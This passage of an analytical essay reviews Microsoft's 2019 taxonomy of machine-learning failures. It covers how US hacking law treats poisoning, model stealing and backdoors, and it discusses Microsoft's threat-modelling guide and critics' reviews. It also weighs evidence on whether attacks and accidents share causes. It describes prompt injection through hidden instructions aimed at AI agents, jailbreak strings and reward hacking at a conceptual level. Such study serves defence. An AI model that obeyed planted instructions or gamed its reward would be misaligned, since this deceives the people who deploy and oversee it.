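- A shoplifter wears make-up that causes the shop's cameras to take her for another person.
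- Teenagers send a lender thousands of skateboarding pictures, all rated as cautious behaviour, for its training data. One of them, a skateboarder, gets a loan and defaults.
- An employee with access to a drug-dosing model reconstructs the patient data behind it.

They argue that a court could rule either way in all five cases. The hidden sound is arguably a command transmitted to a computer, and courts have read the Act broadly when public safety is at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a radio signal that jammed a police and emergency dispatch system counted as a transmission. But none of the five circumvents any security. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner, and the court refused to hold him liable because he had circumvented nothing. The teenagers could likewise say that they had followed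 the lender's rules.

Calo and colleagues first ask where a court would draw the line. If an altered stop sign transmits information to a car, then make-up transmits information to a camera. A court can't use physical harm as the test, because the Act does not always require harm when the computer belongs to the government. A traveller who wore make-up to avoid recognition by airport cameras might then be committing a federal crime. The Act also punishes attempts, so it is unclear whether someone who alters a sign has tried to attack every car that passes.

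Even without the Act, the founder and the shoplifter could still be prosecuted under laws against injuring people and theft. The gap matters more for inversion and model stealing, where the attacker may have done nothing except send queries.

### The Act applied attack by attack

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought the Act probably covered both the buffer overflow and the tampered download, but they were less sure about poisoning. Prosecutors could call the false records "code" that damages the model, but a chatbot like Tay is supposed to learn from whatever people tell it. It is hard to say when an innocuous message becomes malicious, or when such a system counts as damaged. They also thought the Act might cover a cheque perturbed so that a bank's software reads a larger amount.

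Two years later, two of the same authors had changed their minds about perturbation. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a paying customer of an image-recognition service whose terms of use resemble Google's. American appeals courts disagreed at the time about what it meant to exceed authorised access. The narrow reading required a user to get around a technical barrier, while the broad reading also covered using access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking a policy or the terms of service.

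| Entry | Taxonomy's column | Access provision, narrow reading | Access provision, broad reading | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Perturbation | No | No | No | No |
| 2 Poisoning | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| 3 Model inversion | No | No | Possible | No |
| 4 Membership inference | No | No | Possible | No |
| 5 Model stealing | No | No | Possible | No |
| 6 Reprogramming | No | No | Yes | Yes |
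| 9 Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| 11 Software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The taxonomy's column matches the narrow reading of the access provision for all eight attacks. The authors think that poisoning and reprogramming violate the damage provision even without a break-in, so a No in the column does not mean that an attack is legal.

Their treatment of reprogramming is open to question. They find no damage in a perturbation attack because it doesn't destroy or corrupt anything, but they say reprogramming impairs integrity or availability. In both cases the attacker sends a specially made input, receives an answer the owner did not intend, and leaves the model unchanged. If perturbation does no damage, reprogramming probably doesn't either, unless the extra queries slow the service for other people.

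### What *Van Buren* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the disagreement between the appeals courts in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for a man who offered him about $5,000. He used his own valid credentials, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to get that information from that computer and his motive did not matter.

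Justice Barrett's opinion explains the rule with two folders. An employee who has access to Folder Y but not Folder X violates the access provision if she takes a file from Folder X, but not if she takes one from Folder Y, whatever her purpose. The opinion calls this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. The government's reading would have made it a crime for an employee to read the news on an office computer against company policy.

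The Van Buren ruling removes most of the risk in the table's fourth column for a customer who inverts or copies a model through ordinary queries. She is allowed to send those queries, even if the owner dislikes her reason. The ruling supports the taxonomy's No for those entries, but it also undermines the preprint's explanation of the Yes for entries 8 and 10, since "a trusted party misusing their access" fairly describes Van Buren. A provider who plants a backdoor might still be liable for damage because she impairs the model's integrity, but the access provision may not apply to her if the contract let her train the model.

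The Court left open in a footnote whether a gate has to be technical or whether a contract can also close one. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to adopt a technical test, wrote in Lawfare that violating terms of service is not a crime under the Act, but said he had hoped for a clearer account of what a closed gate is. A company might try to use the footnote by rewording its terms to declare the model's weights off limits, instead of forbidding customers to reverse engineer the model. It could then argue that a copied model comes from behind a closed gate. *Van Buren* did not concern the damage provision, so the case against poisoning is as strong as before.

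Owners have other remedies, each with a weakness. They can sue for breach of contract, but only someone who agreed to the terms, so a contract doesn't help against other people who use a copy the attacker has published. Trade secret law, as Siva Kumar and colleagues note, requires owners to show that they took reasonable precautions. Copyright might protect a photograph that an attacker recovers from a model, but it does not protect facts, so it would rarely help the owner of a table of patients' ages and doses.

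### Prompts as a way past a gate

The debate has resumed with language models. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a user can gain access without authorisation by wording a request so that a model produces something it would otherwise refuse, such as malicious code. He calls this prompt injection and compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text and gets records she is not allowed to see. SQL injection is illegal even when the form is open to everybody. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the forbidden information was stored or the model generated it on the spot.

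The comparison shows that a permitted query can still be a break-in, as entry 11 already implied. It is less useful for explaining what barrier the attacker gets past. A database has a rule about who may read which records, and the attacker gets around it. Kilovaty describes a model's restrictions as hard-coded, but developers create many refusals through training, and such a refusal is only a learned tendency to answer some requests and not others. One of his examples is a string of odd characters that makes a model write a post encouraging drunk driving. This is technically a perturbation attack, which the taxonomy lists as not violating access. Kilovaty cites Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a speed bump, and concedes that nobody knows how good a model's safeguards must be to count as a barrier.

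Prompt injection also refers to a different attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for someone else's AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) to read. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody exceeds their access here. The attacker writes only on her own page, and the agent opens only what its user allows. The closest parallel in the taxonomy is the altered stop sign, where the attacker also sends no query.

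### Researchers, repositories and developers

Researchers test systems by attacking them, but Calo and colleagues point out that the Act has no exception for research, although American copyright law has one for research on encryption. Good intentions would therefore not protect a researcher if a court took a broad view of hacking. In their 2020 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and they expected security to benefit. A clause in the terms of service might deter a careful researcher but is unlikely to stop a criminal. Companies that could no longer rely on such clauses would have more reason to build technical protections.

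The ruling did help security researchers, as the title of Project DisCo's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* claims. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act, but companies can still sue under it. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, reports that 23 AI experts were still asking in March 2024 for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, because it was unclear how the Act applied to services like ChatGPT.

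The preprint's three questions about tampered models in public collections have only partial answers:

- **Can prosecutors punish the person who tampered under the Act?** Probably, if she got past a technical barrier to do it. If the collection let her upload the model, the case is weaker under the access provision, and prosecutors would have to show damage.
- **Does a model repository fail in its duty of care if it does not check for tampering?** This is unsettled. Courts have no industry standard to judge a repository by.
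- **Is a developer who unknowingly uses the model liable to her customers?** Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of a drone maker who takes an academic model from a public collection, converts it to another software framework and runs it on a commercial cloud. If the drone injures someone, it is hard even to establish which component failed. Courts have generally not held software vendors liable for attacks on their products.

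Calo and colleagues want developers to bear more responsibility. They propose that the Federal Trade Commission, which already pursues companies for poor security, treat weak resistance to known attacks as a separate unfair practice. That would put pressure on companies without treating the people who trick their products as hackers. More recently, lawyers have turned to a part of the Act that covers reckless damage. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warns that a company could be liable under that part if it deliberately disables an AI system's safeguards while leaving the system connected to outside networks.

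### Attackers with good reasons

An attack may be justified whether or not it is legal. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) note that a face-recognition system cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so researchers who make the system harder to fool hinder both. Albert and colleagues also ask who machine learning should be safe from, in response to a 2019 announcement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that it must be safe and "incapable of being deceived".

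They give possible good uses for three attacks. Someone who suspects that a company trained its face recogniser on her photograph could use membership inference to find out, and perhaps take the company to court. A photographer at a demonstration could perturb her pictures before publishing them, so that software cannot pick out the faces. Someone refused credit could extract information from the lender's model to check whether it relies on race or gender. They classify this last use as model inversion, but it is closer to model stealing because the aim is to learn how the model decides.

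Defences can also make surveillance worse. Albert and colleagues describe a scenario in which protesters wear masks and the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters turn to clothing and then to glasses designed to mislead the software, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or gait. Albert and colleagues admit that the scenario is speculative, and a state that wanted to track people by their gait might do so whether or not anyone wore the glasses.

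They propose that vendors refuse customers with poor human rights records and build in features that log how people use a system and what attacks it faces. They concede that voluntary measures have done little to restrain the spyware industry. The logging proposal might also backfire, because a record of attacks on a police face-recognition system would document the protesters who tried to evade it.

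The lawyers and engineers behind this argument include Kendra Albert and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who also co-wrote the taxonomy. They returned to it in *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), which reviews what researchers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, wrote about the social impact of their own papers. Most of those who worked on attacks and defences assumed that attackers are bad, defenders are good, and a more robust system is desirable whatever its use.

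The taxonomy partly assumes that the attacker is in the wrong. Its definition of an intentional failure is neutral, since an adversary who wants "to attain her goals" may have good ones. But entry 7 describes the sender of an adversarial example as a "malicious entity", and the word "failure" reflects the system owner's point of view. If a police camera doesn't recognise a dissident, the system has failed from the police's point of view, but the dissident is safer. The access column can't distinguish her from a shoplifter who uses make-up to avoid recognition, because the answer is No for both. An engineer may not need to distinguish them, since the same weakness let both through. But a legislator deciding whether to punish them would need to know who was running the camera and why, which the taxonomy does not record.

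## What did listing attacks and accidents together achieve?

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the taxonomy to give different professions a common vocabulary, change how engineers build software, and provide a vocabulary for regulation. They follow each aim with a paragraph headed "Results", but only the engineering one describes a change. Under the first aim, they report that developers and lawyers confused machine learning failures with ordinary data theft, which is the problem the taxonomy was meant to address. Under regulation, they write that policymakers "should find the failure mode catalogue useful", which was still only a hope in 2019.

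### Microsoft's engineering rules

According to the web page, Microsoft changed its Security Development Lifecycle, and its data scientists and security engineers "now share the common language of this taxonomy". Siva Kumar and colleagues go further in the preprint, writing that all Microsoft engineers who build machine learning systems "now have a threat model" to use before release. Neither source gives the number of teams that used the taxonomy or what they found, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked. But Microsoft published both companion documents, so outsiders can at least see what it told its engineers to do.

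Marshall and colleagues write that the taxonomy covers both malicious and accidental behaviour, but that the bug bar based on it "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors". The bug bar's nine rows leave out flaws in ordinary software (entry 11), which Microsoft's existing bug bar already covered. The row on backdoored algorithms describes a supplier who recovers private training data (entry 8) but doesn't mention models that misbehave when they encounter a trigger (entry 10).

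The threat-modelling guide, by the same four people, is meant for security design reviews. The first part lists questions for data scientists and security engineers to discuss together, since few people have both sets of skills. The second part describes the taxonomy's eleven attacks in the same order. For each one, Microsoft gives countermeasures, a severity rating and a "traditional parallel", the ordinary security problem that the attack most resembles.

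In targeted poisoning, for example, an attacker submits antivirus software as malware so that a detector learns to treat it as malicious. The guide rates this attack Critical and compares it to a trojaned host, a computer on which an intruder has hidden software to stay on the network. One countermeasure is to measure the training data daily and raise an alarm if its distribution changes.

The parallel to model inversion in traditional software is a targeted, covert disclosure of information. Its severity rating is Important, or Critical if the attacker extracts sensitive or personal data. The countermeasures are to control who can query the model, limit the number of queries, and return only the information the user needs. A security engineer who has never trained a model can use this entry because she already works with these parallels and ratings.

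| Entry | Traditional parallel in the guide | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Perturbation | Remote elevation of privilege (the attacker gains powers she was not given), or temporary denial of service | Critical or Important |
| 2 Poisoning | Trojaned host if targeted, denial of service if indiscriminate | Critical or Important |
| 3 Model inversion | Covert disclosure of information | Important, or Critical for personal data |
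| 4 Membership inference | Data privacy | Not rated |
| 5 Model stealing | Read-only tampering, disclosure of valuable information | Important or Moderate |
| 6 Reprogramming | Abuse of an account | Important to Critical |
| 7 Physical adversarial example | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8 Malicious provider | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
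| 9 Supply chain | App store that unknowingly hosts malware | Critical |
| 10 Backdoor | Compromised software update | Critical |
| 11 Software dependencies | Compromised open-source component | Variable, up to Critical |
| 12–17 All accidents | None | None |

Siva Kumar and colleagues had warned that comparisons with traditional attacks mislead people, yet the guide he co-wrote compares nearly every machine learning attack to a traditional one. The comparisons work if readers use them only to judge how urgent a problem is. Readers who also use them to choose a remedy may go wrong, for example by cleaning an infected computer but continuing to use the model that learned from its poisoned data. Microsoft was unsure of the parallel for model stealing, which ends with a question mark in the guide.

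Some of the ratings are also hard to justify. An inversion attack in which an outsider extracts personal data is rated Critical, but an attack in which a malicious supplier recovers personal data is rated only Important. One would expect the opposite order, because the supplier gets actual records while the outsider often gets only a likeness.

The guide gives no rating for membership inference, which it calls "a privacy issue, not a security issue," and leaves the response to Microsoft's privacy staff. So Microsoft was already dividing the attacks between teams, even leaving accidents aside.

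Some of the engineering change in the guide was also still a plan. Its main countermeasure for membership inference is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record affects the model much. The guide calls this "a nascent field at Microsoft" and recommends research. For malicious suppliers, it recommends research on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and notes that Microsoft was investing little in the technique.

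### What happened to the accidents

None of the six accidents is among the guide's eleven threats, though a few of the review questions could uncover one. Engineers have to consider how they would notice a skew in their training data, whether they could explain a sudden drop in the model's confidence, and how they would know if its answers were wrong but nobody reported an error. But the heading above all three questions is an instruction to assume that somebody has poisoned the data. The one question about biased data uses trolls as its example.

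Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and its X-ray classifier starts to label healthy patients as ill. An engineer who had prepared for the question about confidence might notice. She could find the name for the problem, distributional shift, in the taxonomy, but neither companion document would include a severity rating or countermeasures for it. If she suspected an attacker instead, she would find both in the guide.

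It is reasonable for security staff to have a document about attacks, and Microsoft may have dealt with accidents elsewhere. For instance, its researchers published a checklist for fairness in AI in 2020. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* cites that checklist, along with the US Defense Department's system safety standard, which grades hazards by the severity and likelihood of the resulting accident. Accidents can therefore be rated. Microsoft announced two companion documents alongside the taxonomy, both for security, and a third could have rated accidents.

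### Who used the vocabulary

MISP, an open-source project for sharing information about cyber threats, has a machine-readable version of the taxonomy with all 17 entries. An analyst can attach its labels to a report so other organisations can search for model stealing or reward hacking under the same name. The file has copying mistakes: the label for physical adversarial examples has the description of reprogramming, and entry 11 is numbered 10. It is unclear how often anyone uses the accident labels, since people who run a threat-sharing system mostly look for attackers.

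The best evidence that policymakers used both halves of the taxonomy is *Key Considerations*, by Eric Horvitz and others. It grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress, and an updated version is an appendix to the commission's final report of March 2021. *Key Considerations* refers readers to the taxonomy for its eleven attacks and lists reward hacking, side effects, distributional shifts and natural adversarial examples as accidents. For both kinds of failure, it recommends red teaming, in which a team tries to make a system fail before it goes into use.

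The advice on accidents is much thinner than the advice on attacks. Against attacks, agencies should assume an offensive posture, use adversarial testing tools and set up teams dedicated to breaking their own systems. Against accidents, they should test a system in a thorough list of realistic conditions, which restates entry 17 as an instruction. The advice on accidents also includes keeping an inventory of outside components and planning for security vulnerabilities in them, but this is a defence against entry 11, an attack. Horvitz and his co-authors also add an accident missing from the taxonomy, in which separately built and tested AI systems behave unexpectedly when they interact.

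This evidence is only partly independent, because Horvitz was a senior Microsoft executive. But the commission's work was for government departments, where readers would have found accidents and attacks under the same heading.

Other users of the taxonomy drew only on its list of attacks. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, wunderwuzzi23's 2020 threat model of a program that recognises pictures of huskies, refers readers to the taxonomy for more information on threats such as inversion and membership inference. *STRIDE AI*, an academic paper on finding vulnerabilities in machine learning systems, describes both intentional and unintentional failures but discusses only the attacks further. It also criticises Microsoft's approach for not defining the security properties at stake. That criticism is fair of the guide, but the taxonomy does define confidentiality, integrity and availability.

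In 2020, Microsoft worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that did not include the 2019 taxonomy's unintentional failures. Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that the matrix had codified "the security failures in AI systems".

A common vocabulary also requires people to mean the same thing by a term, and the three documents of 2019 already differ on reprogramming. In the taxonomy's example, a crafted query makes an image classifier count squares. In the guide and the bug bar, outsiders use a face-recognition service with weak access controls to build a harmful app, such as a deepfake generator. The remedy there is to close accounts and tighten access, because no one has to trick the model. Those steps would not stop a paying customer from reprogramming a classifier with a crafted image.

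Both companion documents also repeat the taxonomy's faulty account of the membership inference experiment. An engineer who consulted all three documents might take the repetition as confirmation.

### The first readers

Bruce Schneier, a widely read security writer, recommended the taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues on 9 December 2019, three days after Microsoft announced it. He noted that it covered both mistakes and attacks and called it "a good basis for threat modeling". His comment was a few lines long and gave no reasons. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) points out that Schneier was at the Berkman Klein Center, like some of the authors. His recommendation was therefore not an outside review, though that doesn't make it wrong.

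Ladkin's message is also a small piece of evidence in favour of listing attacks and accidents together. He found the taxonomy in Schneier's newsletter, so a security publication brought it to safety engineers within nine days of the announcement. Not all of them were convinced. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, replied that some entries were faults in software and others were faults in how people develop it. The accidents also attracted general readers. Boing Boing (2019) picked reward hacking as a favourite, but also reprinted the faulty summary of entry 15.

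One reader who commented on Schneier on Security (2019) thought an "intentional" failure meant one that a builder knowingly risks to save money, such as a bridge designed for a 40,000-pound truck that collapses under an 80,000-pound one. The taxonomy would not call this intentional, because nobody is attacking the bridge. This is only one comment, but the mistake is easy to make because "intentional" could refer to the builder's intention or an attacker's.

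Another reader wanted the taxonomy to include badly chosen objectives. For example, a cancer test trained to make as few errors as possible treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose one model misses five cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while a second misses one and raises 40. The first makes fewer errors, 15 against 41. But if a missed cancer does as much harm as 50 false alarms, the first model does as much harm as 260 false alarms and the second as much as 90. The nearest entry is reward hacking, which the taxonomy limits to reinforcement learning, so this ordinary accident has no entry.

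### Shostack's review

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the documents in January 2020 on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He liked the attempt to put attacks and accidents in one framework and sympathised with the authors because he had found the work hard himself. Most of his criticism concerns how people would use the framework.

He first objects that the list should be divided in more ways. The people who worry about model inversion probably don't also worry about software dependencies, unless a company leaves both to a separate security team, which he thinks leads to insecure designs. He was writing about the attacks, but including accidents makes the problem worse, since the person who writes an agent's reward may not work on model inversion or software dependencies. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020)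 later assigned the documents to different readers, with the taxonomy for engineers and policymakers, the guide for developers and the bug bar for incident responders. Each group can now see which document to open, but a developer who opens the taxonomy still has to find her own entries among the 17.

Shostack also disputes the taxonomy's claim that an attacker needs no special privileges to perturb an X-ray. He pictures the scan in a hospital's data store. Anyone could alter a copy, but an attacker would need permission to put it back, and he counts tampering with the file as misuse in any case. The taxonomy's claim holds for someone already allowed to submit scans, such as a dishonest clinic, but not for an outsider. Shostack suggests that the authors either draw the system and show where the attacker is, or define "misuse" and "traditional notions" of access precisely.

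He has several complaints about the guide:

- **Trust boundaries.** These are the points in a system where data passes from one party's control to another's. The guide asks engineers to change how they view them, but Shostack thinks they only need to include the sources of their training data, which is ordinary threat modelling done thoroughly.
- **Harm to customers.** Three of the eight questions on this subject concern trolling or bad publicity, which he finds too focused on the Tay chatbot.
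- **Timing.** The guide consists largely of review questions, which suggests that a security adviser asks them at the end of a project. He would put them in the future tense ("how will you know?") so that engineers ask them while they can still change the design.

The complaint about timing is partly a matter of emphasis, because Microsoft intended the guide for design reviews, which a team can hold early. But many of the questions are written for a system that already exists.

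Shostack's point about bias is a more serious problem for the list of accidents. He was surprised to find very little on bias in the review questions, the attacks or the accidents, although Microsoft's earlier paper on securing AI had listed recognising it among its engineering challenges. He mentions face recognition that works less well for some races, and software that rates job applications differently depending on the name. Distributional shift might cover some of these cases, but a model can also learn bias from data that represents the world accurately. If a company has rarely promoted women, for example, a model trained on its records may mark women down even if conditions have not changed.

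Shostack leaves open whether a new list was the right approach. The alternative is to fit the attacks into STRIDE, which has six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Many of the guide's traditional parallels already use these terms. The accidents are a better argument for a separate list than the attacks, because most of them would fit STRIDE badly. For example, a robot that breaks a vase hasn't tampered with anything in the security sense.

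### One reference or two lists on a page

On a favourable reading, the taxonomy gave separate professions a single reference. *Key Considerations* supports this, as does how quickly safety engineers heard about the taxonomy. On the other reading, Microsoft published two lists together but sent only one of them to its engineers. The companion documents support this reading, as does Microsoft's indexing of the taxonomy as a "threat taxonomy" under security. Even Microsoft's announcement described the problem as a lack of common terminology for "security threats".

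The second reading fits the engineering aim better, because shared names don't help engineers much if only half of them come with a procedure. The first has more support in policy, where a document can be useful just by reminding officials that a system may fail without being attacked. Microsoft's later guidance has paid more attention to accidents. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, for example, mentions "real-world failures" alongside "adversarial exploits", but it isn't clear that the 2019 list led to this.

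No one appears to have published a measurement of how the taxonomy affected security reviews or incidents. Microsoft could measure this by counting the accidental failures its reviewers found before and after November 2019, and how many of them its teams fixed. A cheaper option would be an experiment in which researchers give two groups of engineers the same descriptions of failures, one group with the joint list and the other with separate lists, and see which group more often chooses the right cause and remedy.

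Public incident records are less suitable. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts reports from the AI Incident Database into intentional and unintentional harm. The number of reports has risen sharply as more organisations use AI, which would hide any effect of a taxonomy. CSET's intentional category also includes misuse and systems that are harmful by design, neither of which requires an attack on the system. A more useful record would show whether staff first treated each failure as an attack or an accident, when they realised any mistake, and which document they were using at the time.

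## When are an attack and an accident the same failure?

The taxonomy classes a failure as intentional if an adversary was trying to subvert the system. But the same weakness in a model can cause both intentional and unintentional failures, and the system may behave identically in both. If a model mislabels a grainy photograph, the photograph doesn't show whether the grain came from a cheap camera or an attacker, so staff may be unable to record whether the failure was an attack or an accident.

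### Random noise and chosen noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that perturbation attacks (entry 1) and common corruption (entry 16) are two forms of the same failure. They relate both to the error set, which contains every input that a model gets wrong. Robustness to corruption depends on how often a randomly damaged image lands in this set, while robustness to attack depends on the distance from a clean image to the nearest point in it.

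For a linear model, which separates two labels by a flat boundary, one of these measurements determines the other. Take a correctly labelled image and add an independent random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value. Most of this noise runs parallel to the boundary and cannot change the label. Only the part pointing straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The model makes an error when this number exceeds the distance $d$ to the boundary, so the error rate $\mu$ is

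$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. Ford and colleagues work out the first two rows below, and the same formula gives the third.

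| Input | Values ($n$) | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

In the largest image, the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the clean photograph than a typical noisy copy is. A change just large enough to reach that error, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0006, which nobody could see. A linear model that fails on one noisy photograph in a hundred therefore has an adversarial example very close to the clean photograph.

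Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely they follow the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then ran an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error it found was close to the prediction. In one example, the model labelled 0.1% of the copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when any wrong label counted, the attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula would predict an error that close only if the model got about 38% of the noisy copies wrong, and the paper doesn't give the total error rate for this picture.

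They also use a theorem that holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This proves that attacks exist near images that are already noisy, such as those from a poor camera, but the evidence for clean images is experimental.

### Does fixing one fix the other?

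If the weakness is shared, a remedy for attacks should also help against accidents. In Ford and colleagues' tests on small images, the remedy helped on average, but not for every kind of damage. The table gives the accuracy of three versions of one network, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Damage | Ordinary training | Training against attacks | Training on mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
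| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation. Noise changes an image abruptly from one pixel to the next, while fog and low contrast change it gradually over large areas. Both kinds of special training make a network less sensitive to abrupt changes but more sensitive to gradual ones.

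A model that recognizes handwritten digits did even worse. Training it against attacks made it resistant to tiny perturbations, but its accuracy on images with random pepper noise was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes tiny changes but not large ones.

Later studies disagree about how much robustness to attacks and robustness to accidents carry over to each other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that a network trained against attacks lost a great deal of accuracy on several kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs. Their own network, trained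 on noise, did well on damaged images and also became slightly harder to attack. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) disputes that the benefit runs only one way, and reports that plain adversarial training can match a more elaborate version on damaged images.

The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), which compared 326 image models. It measured robustness as the share of its normal accuracy that a model keeps, and found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. In 11 matched pairs, training against attacks raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.52, while robustness to corruptions went from 0.66 to 0.62, a difference that could be chance. In another group of models, a long training recipe that was not designed as a defence raised robustness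 to attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 but cut robustness to corruptions from 0.50 to 0.06.

These results show that a developer cannot test for one kind of failure and assume the other is covered. They don't refute the noise argument, which concerns random noise and small perturbations, not fog. The answer may also depend on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that the effect depends on how easily the features separate the classes and how strongly misleading features correlate with the right ones. For images, then, there is good reason to keep two entries in the taxonomy, although they overlap more than their places in the list suggest.

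### Leaks without a thief

Membership inference (entry 4) is an attack, but it often relies on overfitting, which is an accident of training. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) measure an attacker's advantage as the share of training records she correctly flags minus the share of new records she wrongly flags, so guessing at random gives an advantage of zero.

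Consider a very simple attacker, who flags a record whenever the model gets it right. The model of Texas hospital stays was correct for 66% of the stays in its training data and 51% of others. Out of 100 stays of each kind, she flags 66 members and 51 non-members, so her advantage is

$$0.66 - 0.51 = 0.15$$

This is exactly the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. She needs no shadow models or confidence values. Her guesses are poor, since only 66 of the 117 stays she flags (56%) are members. But anyone who measures the gap to check the model's quality also measures how much the model reveals to her. The taxonomy lists the attack but not the overfitting.

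Closing the gap is not enough to prevent the attack. Yeom and colleagues also built a malicious training procedure whose models barely overfit, yet still let an attacker identify exactly which records they were trained on. A developer would get such a model from a dishonest supplier, as in entry 8, and her usual check for overfitting would not detect the problem. Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee. If it limits the influence of each record to $\epsilon$, no attacker can have an advantage above $e^{\epsilon} - 1$, which is about 0.105 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

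Language models can also leak private data when nobody has tampered with them and they don't overfit in the usual sense. In *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They trained a small model on the result and stopped when it did best on new text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. In another test, they planted a random nine-digit number, and the model gave it a higher probability than any other possible number. The second most likely number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

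Somebody who uses such a model to finish her emails might come across a stranger's number. Carlini and colleagues expect that curious or unscrupulous users would then try other openings to see what else the model produces. Under the taxonomy's definitions, the first discovery would be an accident and the later queries would be an attack, though the model and its flaw have not changed. The attack resembles entry 3, model inversion. The accidental discovery matches none of the six accidents in the taxonomy, because the conditions have not shifted, nobody has damaged the input, and no agent is pursuing a reward.

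The remedy is the same whether the leak is an attack or an accident. Differential privacy prevented memorisation, with some loss of quality, while stopping training early and other common measures against overfitting did not. Two ways of training a model can reach almost the same accuracy but differ greatly in how much they memorise, so a company has to test for leaks directly. The distinction between attack and accident matters little here to the engineer who chooses the training method. It still matters to whoever has to find out how many numbers have leaked, since a determined user will have collected more.

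### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the way young Americans talk and learned from its conversations. Some users set out to make it say racist and abusive things and succeeded, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Two days after the launch, the company apologised on its official blog. It blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users, but also admitted that it had overlooked the possibility of this kind of abuse.

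Siva Kumar and colleagues cite that blog post in their entry on poisoning and call the hostile messages "chaff traffic" from an "authorized attacker". But poisoning does not cover everything that happened, because some of the offensive posts reportedly came from users who told Tay to repeat a sentence, which works without tainted training data.

Tay's failure was both an attack and a design fault. People deliberately worked together to make the chatbot fail. But Microsoft had connected a system that learns from strangers to a public site where strangers are often abusive, and let it publish the results under the company's name. A designer could have predicted the outcome without anticipating a coordinated attack.

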